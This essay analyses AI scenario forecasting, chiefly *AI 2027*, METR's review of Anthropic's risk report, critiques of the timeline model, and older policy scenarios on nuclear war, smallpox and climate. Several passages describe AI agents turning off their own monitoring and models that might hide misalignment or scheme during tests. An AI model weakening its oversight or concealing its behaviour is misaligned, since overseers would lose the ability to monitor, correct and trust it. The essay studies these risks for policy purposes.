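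In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain has a similar problem with Agent-3 months before the committee meets. Agent-3's behaviour in tests could mean that it has properly adopted the company's rules, that it will behave differently when circumstances change, or that it is plotting and waiting. Most staff assume the first explanation because they have no specific evidence for the others, and the company expects the doubters to prove their case. When a problem appears, the researchers train it away without knowing whether they have removed the cause.

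Over-persistence plausibly explains the real cases. An agent that tries too hard to finish a job may well turn off whatever gets in its way, and two incidents are weak evidence of a longer-term plan. OpenAI also published the incidents before it could explain them, whereas in *AI 2027* the public learns of the evidence through a leak. But over-persistence is not a very reassuring explanation, because an overeager agent with its monitoring turned off can still cause unintended harm.

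In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Rodriguez asks why companies can't simply learn from each incident. Kokotajlo answers that people can't test for many of the failures that would be catastrophic, because a misaligned AI might hide them. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that the AIs are behaving better or that they are hiding more. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain faces this doubt when Agent-3 seems to become more honest. Reading a model's written reasoning has helped researchers tell the difference, but this method is becoming less reliable.

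### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

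METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A risk that is low only because capabilities are limited will not stay low for long if capabilities grow quickly. METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The review also appeared about three months after the date it assessed, and by then Anthropic could have had better models to which the July conclusion no longer applied.

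METR had enough access to form a judgement but no authority to stop anything. The public could read that judgement but couldn't see all the evidence behind it. Anthropic had both the evidence and the authority. A company in that position may well act responsibly, as Anthropic did over Mythos, but nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to act. Amodei's proposed law would give the government that power.

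OpenBrain's committee has positive reasons to suspect Agent-4, while METR's review mostly found that Anthropic could not prove its models were safe. That finding is a strong reason to wait if the company must show that its model is safe before building a more capable one, but no reason to slow down if doubters must show that the model is dangerous, as at OpenBrain. Better evidence may not come soon enough to settle whether a model is safe, so somebody has to decide beforehand who has to prove what.

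### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. They compare this to defence planning, in which officials prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

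The second trigger may not be far off. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August. But a company approaching a threshold has a reason to measure in a way that keeps it below, so an outside evaluator would need to check the figure. Both triggers also concern what AI can do, which is easier to measure than whether it is misaligned. They are therefore useful for deciding when to demand stronger proof of safety, but much less so for judging whether a particular model is misaligned.

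A trigger helps people recognise the moment and makes doing nothing harder to excuse, but it doesn't give them the means to act. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted secure communications, a way to shut down particular systems, and a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. The United States and China now have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which covers part of the last request. The other two would take longer because they involve equipment in thousands of privately owned buildings.

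Triggers could also cover unexplained behaviour. If an agent weakened its own monitoring, for instance, a rule might require the company to stop using the agent for AI research until an independent evaluator accepted an explanation. The rule would cause false alarms, and each one would reduce the company's lead. If the rule applied to every American company, they would at least all face the same risk of interruption, though Chinese companies would not.

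Companies would probably press for a weaker rule after the first few false alarms. Governments would also have many other demands on their attention, and in Intelligence Rising even those that began by taking safety seriously sometimes lost interest. A rule backed by a regulator and a budget is more likely to survive such a period than a president's private resolve to act when the time comes.

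## Whether scenario results go beyond their assumptions

A regulator who asked for such a rule would probably point to a story like *AI 2027*, and opponents would answer that a story proves nothing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeats his earlier verdict that it is "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Written out as an argument, the charge goes like this:

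1. A scenario's ending follows from its assumptions.
2. The assumptions are its authors' judgements.
3. The ending is therefore no evidence that the judgements are right or that the events will happen.

Marcus wrote the essay after Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast dates in 2025, and took the delay as confirmation that AGI was not close. The team's forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, which weakens that argument. But more accurate dates would not answer the criticism, because people can guess correctly without evidence.

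### What follows from the assumptions

Part of *AI 2027* follows from its assumptions. The forecast of when AI will automate coding comes from a computer program of about 300 lines, and anyone who enters the same numbers gets much the same spread of dates. But the assumptions about AI don't determine how the committee votes, and therefore whether most people survive. The endings were chosen separately, so the criticism that a scenario only restates its assumptions is too mild for the political half of the story.

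People can learn something from a result even when it follows strictly from their own assumptions. Chess players know all the rules and still have to work out whether a position is lost. The AI Futures Project wanted a treaty in its scenario before it realised that the treaty needed inspection equipment nobody had built.

Some of the assumptions are based on data. The coding forecast starts from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and adds guesses about systems that don't exist yet. Readers need to know how much of the result comes from the measurements and how much from the guesses, but they often can't tell.

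Reasoning forwards from an assumption can make the assumption less likely, but never more likely. If a set of assumptions implies something false, at least one of them is wrong. A critic used this method on the coding forecast in June 2025, and the forecast changed.

### Why detail persuades people

Psychologists have a good explanation of why scenarios seem more probable than they are. In "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been politically active as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

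Experts make this error too. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although its scenario required an extra event. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

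Writing about energy scenarios in 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable and makes it harder for people to think of other ways to reach the same outcome.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Even if each step has a 95 percent chance, the whole scenario has only about a 60 percent chance. A reader who finds every step plausible will probably estimate a much higher chance for the whole.

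Critics can misuse this calculation as well. It works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If AI started to automate research, a theft by China, a race and a worried White House would all become more likely, so multiplying their current probabilities would give too low a result. In the extreme case, ten events that each have an 80 percent chance could all depend on the same cause, and the chance of all ten happening would still be 80 percent.

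### When the broad outcome is enough

Few policies depend on every part of a scenario coming true. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agrees that many of the scenario's specific details are unlikely, as the details of any future would be. The team tried to get the most important points right, such as how quickly AI improves.

Perhaps only three of the ten steps matter to an official deciding whether to pay for inspection equipment: AI greatly speeds up its own research, America and China both take part, and neither can check what the other is doing. If each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all three happening is 51 percent. Her decision doesn't depend on whether anyone copies a model from 25 servers in February.

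Marcus says there is only a very small chance of events going exactly as *AI 2027* describes, which is true but would be equally true of a detailed story in which nothing much happened. The official should worry more about his other claim, that the future might not go "anything at all like" the scenario. Morgan and Keith's second point should also worry her, but for the opposite reason. Someone who has read a vivid story about a committee in October may overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the chance of losing control of AI in some other way.

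Forecasters who fall back on a scenario's broad outcome still have to give that outcome its own probability, which they can't get from the story. They also have to define the outcome beforehand, or they will be able to say they were right about it whatever happens.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The program behind the coding forecast estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder. Its simpler version uses the AI's time horizon. In early 2025 the best model's time horizon was 15 minutes, meaning that it completed tasks that would take a person 15 minutes 80 percent of the time. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, thought 1.5 months would be enough.

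They gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On the first, the time horizon doubles at a fixed interval:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀)

H₀ is the time horizon at the start and T₀ is the doubling time, which they put at 4.5 months. On the second curve, which they called superexponential, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that about 3.65. The time needed for n doublings is then:

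t(n) = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T₀ ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. At that point the time horizon is infinite. The same curve, written as a time horizon, is:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T₀)^(−6.6)

The bracket reaches zero at 45 months, and a negative power of zero is infinite.

A computational physicist writing as titotal examined the program in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The most striking objection was that the date when the projection reaches infinity does not depend on how capable AI is today or how capable it needs to become. The table applies the two formulas, assuming 167 working hours in a month and ignoring any help from AI with research.

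| Growth in the time horizon | Fixed doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| From 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| From 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |
| From 15 minutes to infinity | Never | 45 months |

A Reddit user changed the starting point in the real program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

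METR had only 11 data points, too few to show which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well, and by 2030 the time horizon was infinite on one and a few months on the other. By choosing which points to ignore, titotal drew six curves whose dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

### The reply, and a bug

The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), much of which Lifland wrote. The team still believes in the superexponential curve and thinks it should have given the curve more weight. Its main argument is that an AI that could do at least 80 percent of the tasks people can do, however long they took, would by definition have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the time horizon must at some stage grow faster than a curve with a fixed doubling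 time, because that curve never reaches infinity.

Lifland also argues that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Anyone working on a project for years has to plan, divide up the work and notice mistakes, and an AI that learns to do this well for one long project can probably do it for others. Progressing from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore be easier than progressing from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

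Lifland says that someone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since doublings get easier as AI gets more capable. This adjustment works, because an AI with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years to double it and about 160 years to reach an infinite one.

The argument gives a decent reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but the date still comes mostly from intuition. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the curve reaches infinity after T₀ ÷ (1 − d). The original program set d to 0.9. Lifland later estimated d from his own sense of how much harder longer coding projects are, and got about 0.93 when he compared hours with weeks and about 0.7 when he compared weeks with years. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, those values put the infinity 64 months and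 15 months away, respectively.

titotal also ran the program backwards. It contained an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and going back to 2022 this implied that progress had since become about 66 percent faster. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster. The cause was a bug. The speedup was supposed to rise from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 (in Lifland's settings) when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, the program used the geometric mean of the two figures, √(1.1 × 8.5), which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9.

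Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months. The team also dealt with problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, found, and made a few small improvements of its own. Together, these changes moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

The bug shows how assumptions can be tested by what they imply. The program implied something its own authors believed to be false, and they changed the forecast once somebody pointed it out. A forecast that only names a year could not have been tested this way.

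Another of titotal's findings supports the original charge. The team's preferred version of the forecast began with a curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. But the program never used that curve. It used dates the forecasters had entered themselves for when AI would reach the top scores. The team replied that the curve had informed those dates and that the write-up had listed them, but it agreed that this step had little point and later dropped it. A casual reader could easily have thought the forecast depended on the data more than it did.

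### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on models with so little support, and advises people to choose plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team agrees with the advice about plans but thinks that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Refusing to guess when AGI will arrive doesn't help much, because a person who goes ahead without considering it is acting as if AGI were far away.

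Lifland also points out that "extreme uncertainty" could mean either an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years or taking seriously the researchers who expect it in two years. An official can't choose a robust plan without some idea of which futures it has to work in.

Outside readers took intermediate positions. The LessWrong essay *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique, and its author had already set the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero when experimenting with the program. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too much.

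Both sides have a point. The program was a reasonable way to find out what one would have to assume to get a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date given in the story, but it was a poor reason to believe that date.

### How far one judgement moves the date

By April 2026 the team was forecasting the Automated Coder, a similar milestone, with a newer model. Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought it required from three years to one. With a fixed doubling time, the effect on the date is:

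change in date = doubling time × log₂(old requirement ÷ new requirement)

Going from one year to three takes log₂(3) doublings, or about 1.6. At four months per doubling, the milestone arrives about 6.3 months sooner. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, it would arrive 11 months sooner.

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median moved by roughly a year and a half. About half a year of that therefore came from one person's opinion of Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the rest came from a shorter estimated doubling time, which had better evidence. For a milestone ten doublings away, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings the date forward by 15 months.

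The formula also explains why people who disagree greatly about the requirement can still expect similar dates. Lifland's 2025 requirement of 10 years was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's 1.5 months, but at four months per doubling, that difference delays the forecast date by only 25 months. So as long as the trend continues, the forecast that AI will automate coding within several years is fairly robust, though the predicted year still depends on the requirement.

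Both forecasts fail if the trend stops. One of titotal's six curves levels off at a time horizon of ten hours, and on that curve no change to the requirement for a superhuman coder would make the predicted date hold. Whether the doublings will continue is therefore a more useful question for critics of the forecast than what a superhuman coder needs.

### A chip limit under scrutiny

Unlike these calculations, which test forecasts, scenario scrutiny tests policies. Larsen complains that most plans for advanced AI are abstract enough to fit many futures, so nobody discovers the contradictions that would arise in any particular one. One plan he would like someone to write out is an arms-control treaty for AI chips, which would limit either how many each country owns or how many it adds each year.

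Suppose America and China begin talks on such a treaty in 2029, and America still has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, as Parrack estimates. The negotiators first have to decide what to limit. New chips are easy to count because they come from a few factories, but limiting only new chips would preserve America's advantage, so China would have little reason to sign. America would have little reason to agree that both countries should come down to the same total, because it would have to scrap or switch off most of its chips.

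A member of the AI Futures Project, discussing scenario scrutiny on the project's blog, says it counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor goes against its own incentives. A scenario that asks an actor to give something up therefore needs to include something that makes up for the loss. In a treaty on chips, for instance, China might accept a lower limit in return for American research, but the treaty would then cover much more than chips.

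The President then has to enforce it. The chips belong to companies, many of which will have borrowed to buy them, so Congress would probably have to pass a law and pay compensation. Friedman made the same objection to Plan A. A reader in the blog discussion argues that every concrete scenario contains unstated assumptions about who may decide and who can overrule them, and that many scenarios fail because nobody has the assumed authority. Writing the scene does at least require the author to name someone who makes the decision.

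If both governments manage this, they freeze their computing power for five years, but algorithms continue to improve. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps halving every year, then after five years the same chips can train a model that would have needed 32 times as many when the treaty began. A fixed limit on chips therefore doesn't stop AI from advancing. To do that, either the limit has to fall every year, or inspectors have to restrict research too, which a treaty about chips was supposed to avoid.

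If the treaty collapsed, the policy would do better than Plan A. Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A would mostly not apply, because countries would restart the race with roughly the chips they had in 2029. The race would still be faster than before, because they would have better algorithms.

So the chip limit survives, but as a different proposal that needs a side payment to China, an act of Congress and a limit that tightens each year. A politician can learn this without knowing how likely the treaty is.

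The test depends on the writer's judgment. A writer can favor a plan by giving it easy obstacles, or make it look bad by inventing a foolish president. One reader of the blog objected that leaders like Donald Trump don't reliably follow their countries' incentives. The team member replied that incentives are a sanity check, and that a plan may rely on a president behaving irrationally if its author can argue that he probably will. This is reasonable, but it gives a determined author plenty of room to reach the result they want. Larsen would like many competing scenarios, including for plans he thinks are worse than Plan A. These would be more convincing if a plan's opponents wrote some of them.

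### Asking conditional questions

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. They find that small teams or individuals wrote most of the influential models and that hardly anyone has tried to reproduce the results. In one well-known model, which compares computing power with the human brain, a modest change to one biological estimate can move the forecast date by decades. They want independent groups to rebuild such models and look for the assumptions that break them, as titotal did for *AI 2027* in spare time. They also want forecasters to be independent of the AI companies, though they disclose that language models from three of those companies drafted most of the review.

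To make forecasts more useful, they recommend conditional questions about how an outcome would change under different decisions. Scenarios are a good source of these questions. *AI 2027* suggests asking how likely the government is to learn within a month that a company has automated most of its research, with and without a law requiring audits.

As an invented example, suppose forecasters thought there was a one-in-four chance that a company would automate most of its research in the next two years. They also thought that, if this happened, the government would have a 70 percent chance of finding out in time with audits and a 20 percent chance without them. The audits would then add 12.5 percentage points (a quarter of the 50-point difference) to the chance that the automation happened and the government found out in time. A minister could compare a result like this with the cost of the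 audits.

Sarma and colleagues advise choosing some triggers in advance. They want a trigger to make officials reassess their plans, but they doubt that it should set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that its designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to define beforehand, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them.

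That is a fair account of what has happened, but it also supports the automatic rules that Sarma and colleagues distrust. If officials reassess after every milestone and never act, more reassessment may not help. A narrow rule, such as suspending an agent that has weakened its own monitoring, seems safer to automate than a broad one that would halt all research when AI reached a certain test score.

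### Where a probability has to come from

A finished scenario shows that its writers found no contradiction in it, though it may still contain one. It can also show what else would have to be true for a policy to work, and what would follow from a set of beliefs about AI. None of this makes the beliefs likely. To judge how likely they are, readers need evidence from outside the scenario, namely measurements and the accuracy of similar past forecasts.

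The record of such forecasts is not very encouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. They also describe an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted AI's scores on several tests. On a mathematics test, the actual score was higher than almost anything the forecasters had thought plausible. Skilled generalist forecasters underestimated progress the most, and they were still underestimating it in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

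Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, so that people can give more weight to forecasters who do well. The graded predictions in *AI 2027* serve a similar purpose for a single team. But success on short-term questions may not carry over to longer-term ones. A forecaster who is very good at predicting next year's test scores may have no special insight into whether a president would sign a treaty.

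Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about steady improvement in computer chips became a target that the industry planned around, which helped make it true. Marcus suspects *AI 2027* could have a similar effect, and calls it practically marketing material for companies that want to raise money by saying AGI is close. Its warning could equally lead governments to slow AI down, and the scenario would then look wrong because people had believed it. In either case, it would be hard to tell from the outcome alone whether the original assumptions were right.

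## What scenarios did to policy on nuclear war, pandemics and climate

Historians and scientists have studied how older scenarios about nuclear war, pandemics, oil and climate affected policy. Some of these scenarios are famous for having changed a leader's mind, but several of those stories look weaker when the events are put in chronological order. The clearest example of a scenario influencing policy is WarGames, a film about a teenage hacker.

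### The Day After and Reagan's arms policy

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and many survivors die of radiation sickness. Officials in President Ronald Reagan's administration had been saying that people could survive a nuclear war, and one had recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt. ABC called the film apolitical, but the director told journalists that the network was paying to "call Ronald Reagan a liar". Overpeck found in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (2012) that the film's writer had relied on books that favoured disarmament or stressed the destruction of nuclear war.

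Reagan watched a tape of the film in October. Craig (2023), in an article also called *The Day After*, writes that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The scholarly version of this claim comes from Beth Fischer's 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, Fischer argues that the administration reversed its Soviet policy in the ten weeks between a harsh speech by the deputy secretary of state and a conciliatory one by Reagan. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* lists three events she thinks alarmed him: the film, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner, and Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the start of a nuclear war.

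| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January 1983 | Reagan signs a directive that makes arms control one of four subjects to pursue with the Soviet Union |
| 8 March | In his "evil empire" speech, he also calls for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons |
| 1 September | A Soviet fighter shoots down the Korean airliner |
| 10 October | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| 31 October | The deputy secretary of state calls the Soviet Union the greatest threat to world security |
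| Early November | NATO holds Able Archer |
| 18 November | Military chiefs brief Reagan on the plan for nuclear war |
| 19 November | His advisers discuss a speech to clarify Soviet policy |
| 20 November | ABC broadcasts the film |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives the conciliatory speech |

The directive is the main evidence against the strong claim, because Reagan signed it nine months before he saw the film. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* treats it as the origin of the policy that his staff then tried to carry out. Reagan also gave the harshest speech three weeks after he saw the film.

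Reagan also took a different lesson from the film than its makers intended. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and that his own reaction was to do everything possible to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. By 18 November, he was calling it "anti-nuke" propaganda and planning to "take it over" as an argument for his existing policy. His secretary of state, George Shultz, made that argument on ABC straight after the broadcast. A memo released by the Reagan Library (2022) proposes a newspaper article to discourage conservatives from attacking ABC, because quibbling about such a powerful film would only hurt their own side.

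Public opinion did not change much either. In 1982 polls, as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured freezing nuclear arsenals. Overpeck cites one poll that found no change in support for the freeze movement after the broadcast and another in which more people backed Reagan's policies. American missiles went to Europe as planned, and arms talks did not resume for more than a year.

Reagan had other reasons to seek an agreement. He had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years, and declassified minutes described in War on the Rocks show that their "total elimination" was still his goal in 1984. The History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* reports that officials prepared a briefing for him in February 1982 that predicted up to 80 million American losses in a Soviet attack. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives much of the credit to the antinuclear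 movement, which the administration fought in public while adapting its arms control policy to the movement's popularity.

The diary suggests another reason Reagan may have softened his policy. On 18 November, he wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them America had no such intention. The film shows what bombs do to Kansas and contains nothing about Soviet fears. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan's national security adviser later recalled discussing the Soviet reaction to the Able Archer exercise with him several times that month. Reagan may have been responding to a near miss that never happened. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet leaders never took the exercise for a real attack, though other historians disagree.

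The speech also had a more ordinary purpose. Reagan wrote that his staff had crafted it to counter Soviet propaganda that he was insincere about peace, according to the Office of the Historian's *158. Editorial Note*. The film probably deepened a dread he already had, but it is hard to name a decision that would have gone differently without it.

### A teenage hacker and a presidential directive

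The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, is much more likely to have changed policy. Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983, on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. A few days later, he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether it could really happen.

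Vessey came back a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think", as Fred Kaplan (2016) recounts. The question set off a series of studies that ended 15 months later in NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

Experts already knew this. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been warning about such break-ins since 1967. The film prompted the president to ask about them. His question was narrow enough for a general to answer in a week, and the people who had to act on the answer worked for the president. Even this success was partly reversed in 1987, when Congress took much of the new authority over civilian computers away from the National Security Agency.

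### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

In June 2001, twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council in a two-day exercise called Dark Winter. According to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, the scenario began with an attack that infected 3,000 people with smallpox. The players soon ran short of vaccine and hospital beds, and federal and state authorities quarrelled. In the worst case, 3 million people would catch the disease and a million would die.

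These numbers depend on the assumption that each patient would infect ten others. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American for *Uncertain Threat* that patients had rarely infected more than two or three people, if any. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) reports that Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert, objected that the historical average was three. The table shows how much the difference in infection rates matters if nobody isolates patients or vaccinates their contacts.

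| | Each patient infects 10 | Each infects 3 | Each infects 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected in the attack | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| First round of spread | 30,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Second round | 300,000 | 27,000 | 12,000 |
| Third round | 3,000,000 | 81,000 | 24,000 |
| Total | 3.3 million | 120,000 | 45,000 |

Supporters of wider vaccination could point to real outbreaks that were worse than average. In 1970, a patient in a German hospital infected 19 people, one of whom had only briefly entered the lobby. But a planner who treats such cases as typical will overestimate the epidemic about thirtyfold by the third round of infection.

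At first the exercise changed little. In the same month, the government's vaccine advisers updated their guidance and judged the risk of exposure too low to justify vaccinating people in advance. After the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed, officials in Washington became far more interested. By October, Randall Larsen, who had helped design Dark Winter, was briefing senior officials almost constantly, according to NNBW's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*. Vice President Dick Cheney asked him what a biological weapon looked like, and Larsen carried a vial of harmless powder to show people. A Senate hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 107-431*) followed a presentation of the exercise. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to the exercise several times.

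In June 2002, the chairman of the vaccine advisers suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 people who would respond to an outbreak. In July, the *New York Times* reported that the government was planning for half a million. In October, the advisers endorsed that number. Their chairman explained that any of 5,100 hospitals might receive the first patient, and each would need a team of about 100. One member dissented and said it felt as if "the course was already set". In December, President George W. Bush announced a policy of vaccinating the half-million first, then up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and then any member of the public who insisted.

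The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) found little information about how the top officials reached this decision. Its chapter on the policy's origins describes the anthrax letters, suspicions that Iraq had the virus, and the approaching war, but does not mention Dark Winter. Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination because he doubted that the health department could vaccinate people quickly enough after an attack, a problem very close to the one Dark Winter had dramatised. The exercise may well have influenced him, but nobody has shown that it did.

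Most health workers refused the vaccine, which can have serious side effects. By 28 March 2003, clinics had given 29,584 doses, about 6 percent of the target, according to The Nation's *A Pox on America*. The civilian programme stopped at about 40,000. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (Meltzer, 2003) supports the health workers' decision. Meltzer calculated that a health worker would benefit from advance vaccination only if an attack causing 1,000 first cases had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, and the worker then had more than a 1-in-100 chance of meeting an infectious patient. For a member of the public, he calculated, the vaccine was more dangerous than smallpox even if such an attack had a 1-in-10 chance of happening.

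The exercise supported buying more vaccine much better than it supported vaccinating people before an attack. A country without enough vaccine is in trouble whether each patient infects three people or ten, so buying more was sensible. Even *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics*, which describes the science behind the vaccination campaign as shaky, calls the increase in production prudent. Vaccinating people in advance made sense only if an attack was fairly likely, and the exercise had simply assumed one.

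### Rehearsals for a pandemic

Later exercises had less effect, although the danger was more real. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X in May 2018, with former officials as players. In the scenario, an engineered virus killed 150 million people. In October 2019, the center held Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Its scenario was a new coronavirus that spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million. For much of 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about an influenza pandemic that began in China. It revealed shortages of equipment and confusion over who was in charge.

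The United States still entered 2020 without enough masks or tests. Event 201 took place about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of Covid-19, so nobody could have carried out its recommendations in time. The failure to act on earlier warnings is harder to excuse, but stockpiles cost money every year and no disaster had yet persuaded Congress to pay for them.

Some people then cited Event 201 as proof that somebody had planned the pandemic. In January 2020, the Johns Hopkins centre had to explain publicly that it had not made a prediction.

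### From an extreme pathway to "business as usual"

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, used a computer model to argue that population and industry would collapse during the twenty-first century if growth continued as before. It sold millions of copies and won over Sicco Mansholt, who became president of the European Commission that March. Mansholt wanted Europe to stop treating economic growth as its main goal. But he had less than a year in office, one of his vice-presidents opposed him, and no government had a policy for living without growth. Researchers at the University of Sussex showed that steady improvements in technology would postpone the collapse the model predicted.

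Climate scientists had a different problem with RCP8.5, which many scientists and journalists called "business as usual" and readers took for a forecast. It is the highest of four pathways that climate scientists adopted around 2011 to compare their models. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The pathway combines rapid population growth, slow technical progress and heavy coal use, with no climate policy. It is useful for research because strong warming is easy to tell apart from natural variation.

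Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020, pointing out that such emissions would require burning about five times as much coal by the end of the century, more than some estimates of what can be mined. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that the pathway had matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1 percent. That makes it reasonable to use the pathway for the next few decades, but a good match over 15 years is weak evidence about coal use in 2100.

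RCP8.5's influence on policy is hard to measure because no single decision rests on it, but its misuse is easier to document. When US government scientists used it alongside a lower pathway in their 2018 climate assessment, the White House dismissed the report as based on the most extreme scenario. President Trump's May 2025 executive order on scientific standards cited RCP8.5 as an example of agencies misusing science. Scientists who had presented an extreme case as the expected one made it easy for opponents to reject the rest of their work.

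### Shell and the evidence from business

Shell is the standard success story for scenario planning. In 1972, a team led by Pierre Wack warned the company's directors that oil-exporting countries would soon have good reason to restrict supply and that prices could jump, as they did in late 1973. Writing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack credited the scenarios with preparing managers to respond faster than their competitors.

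Wack also admitted that his first attempt had failed. Managers found the early scenarios interesting but carried on as before, because a list of uncertainties gave them nothing to decide. The team then challenged a specific belief, that oil supply would keep growing smoothly, by showing managers what would have to happen for it to be true. This account of how a scenario might work is plausible, but it comes from the man who wrote the scenarios, and Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, later disputed parts of the story. There is also no way to test what Shell would have done in 1973 without the scenarios.

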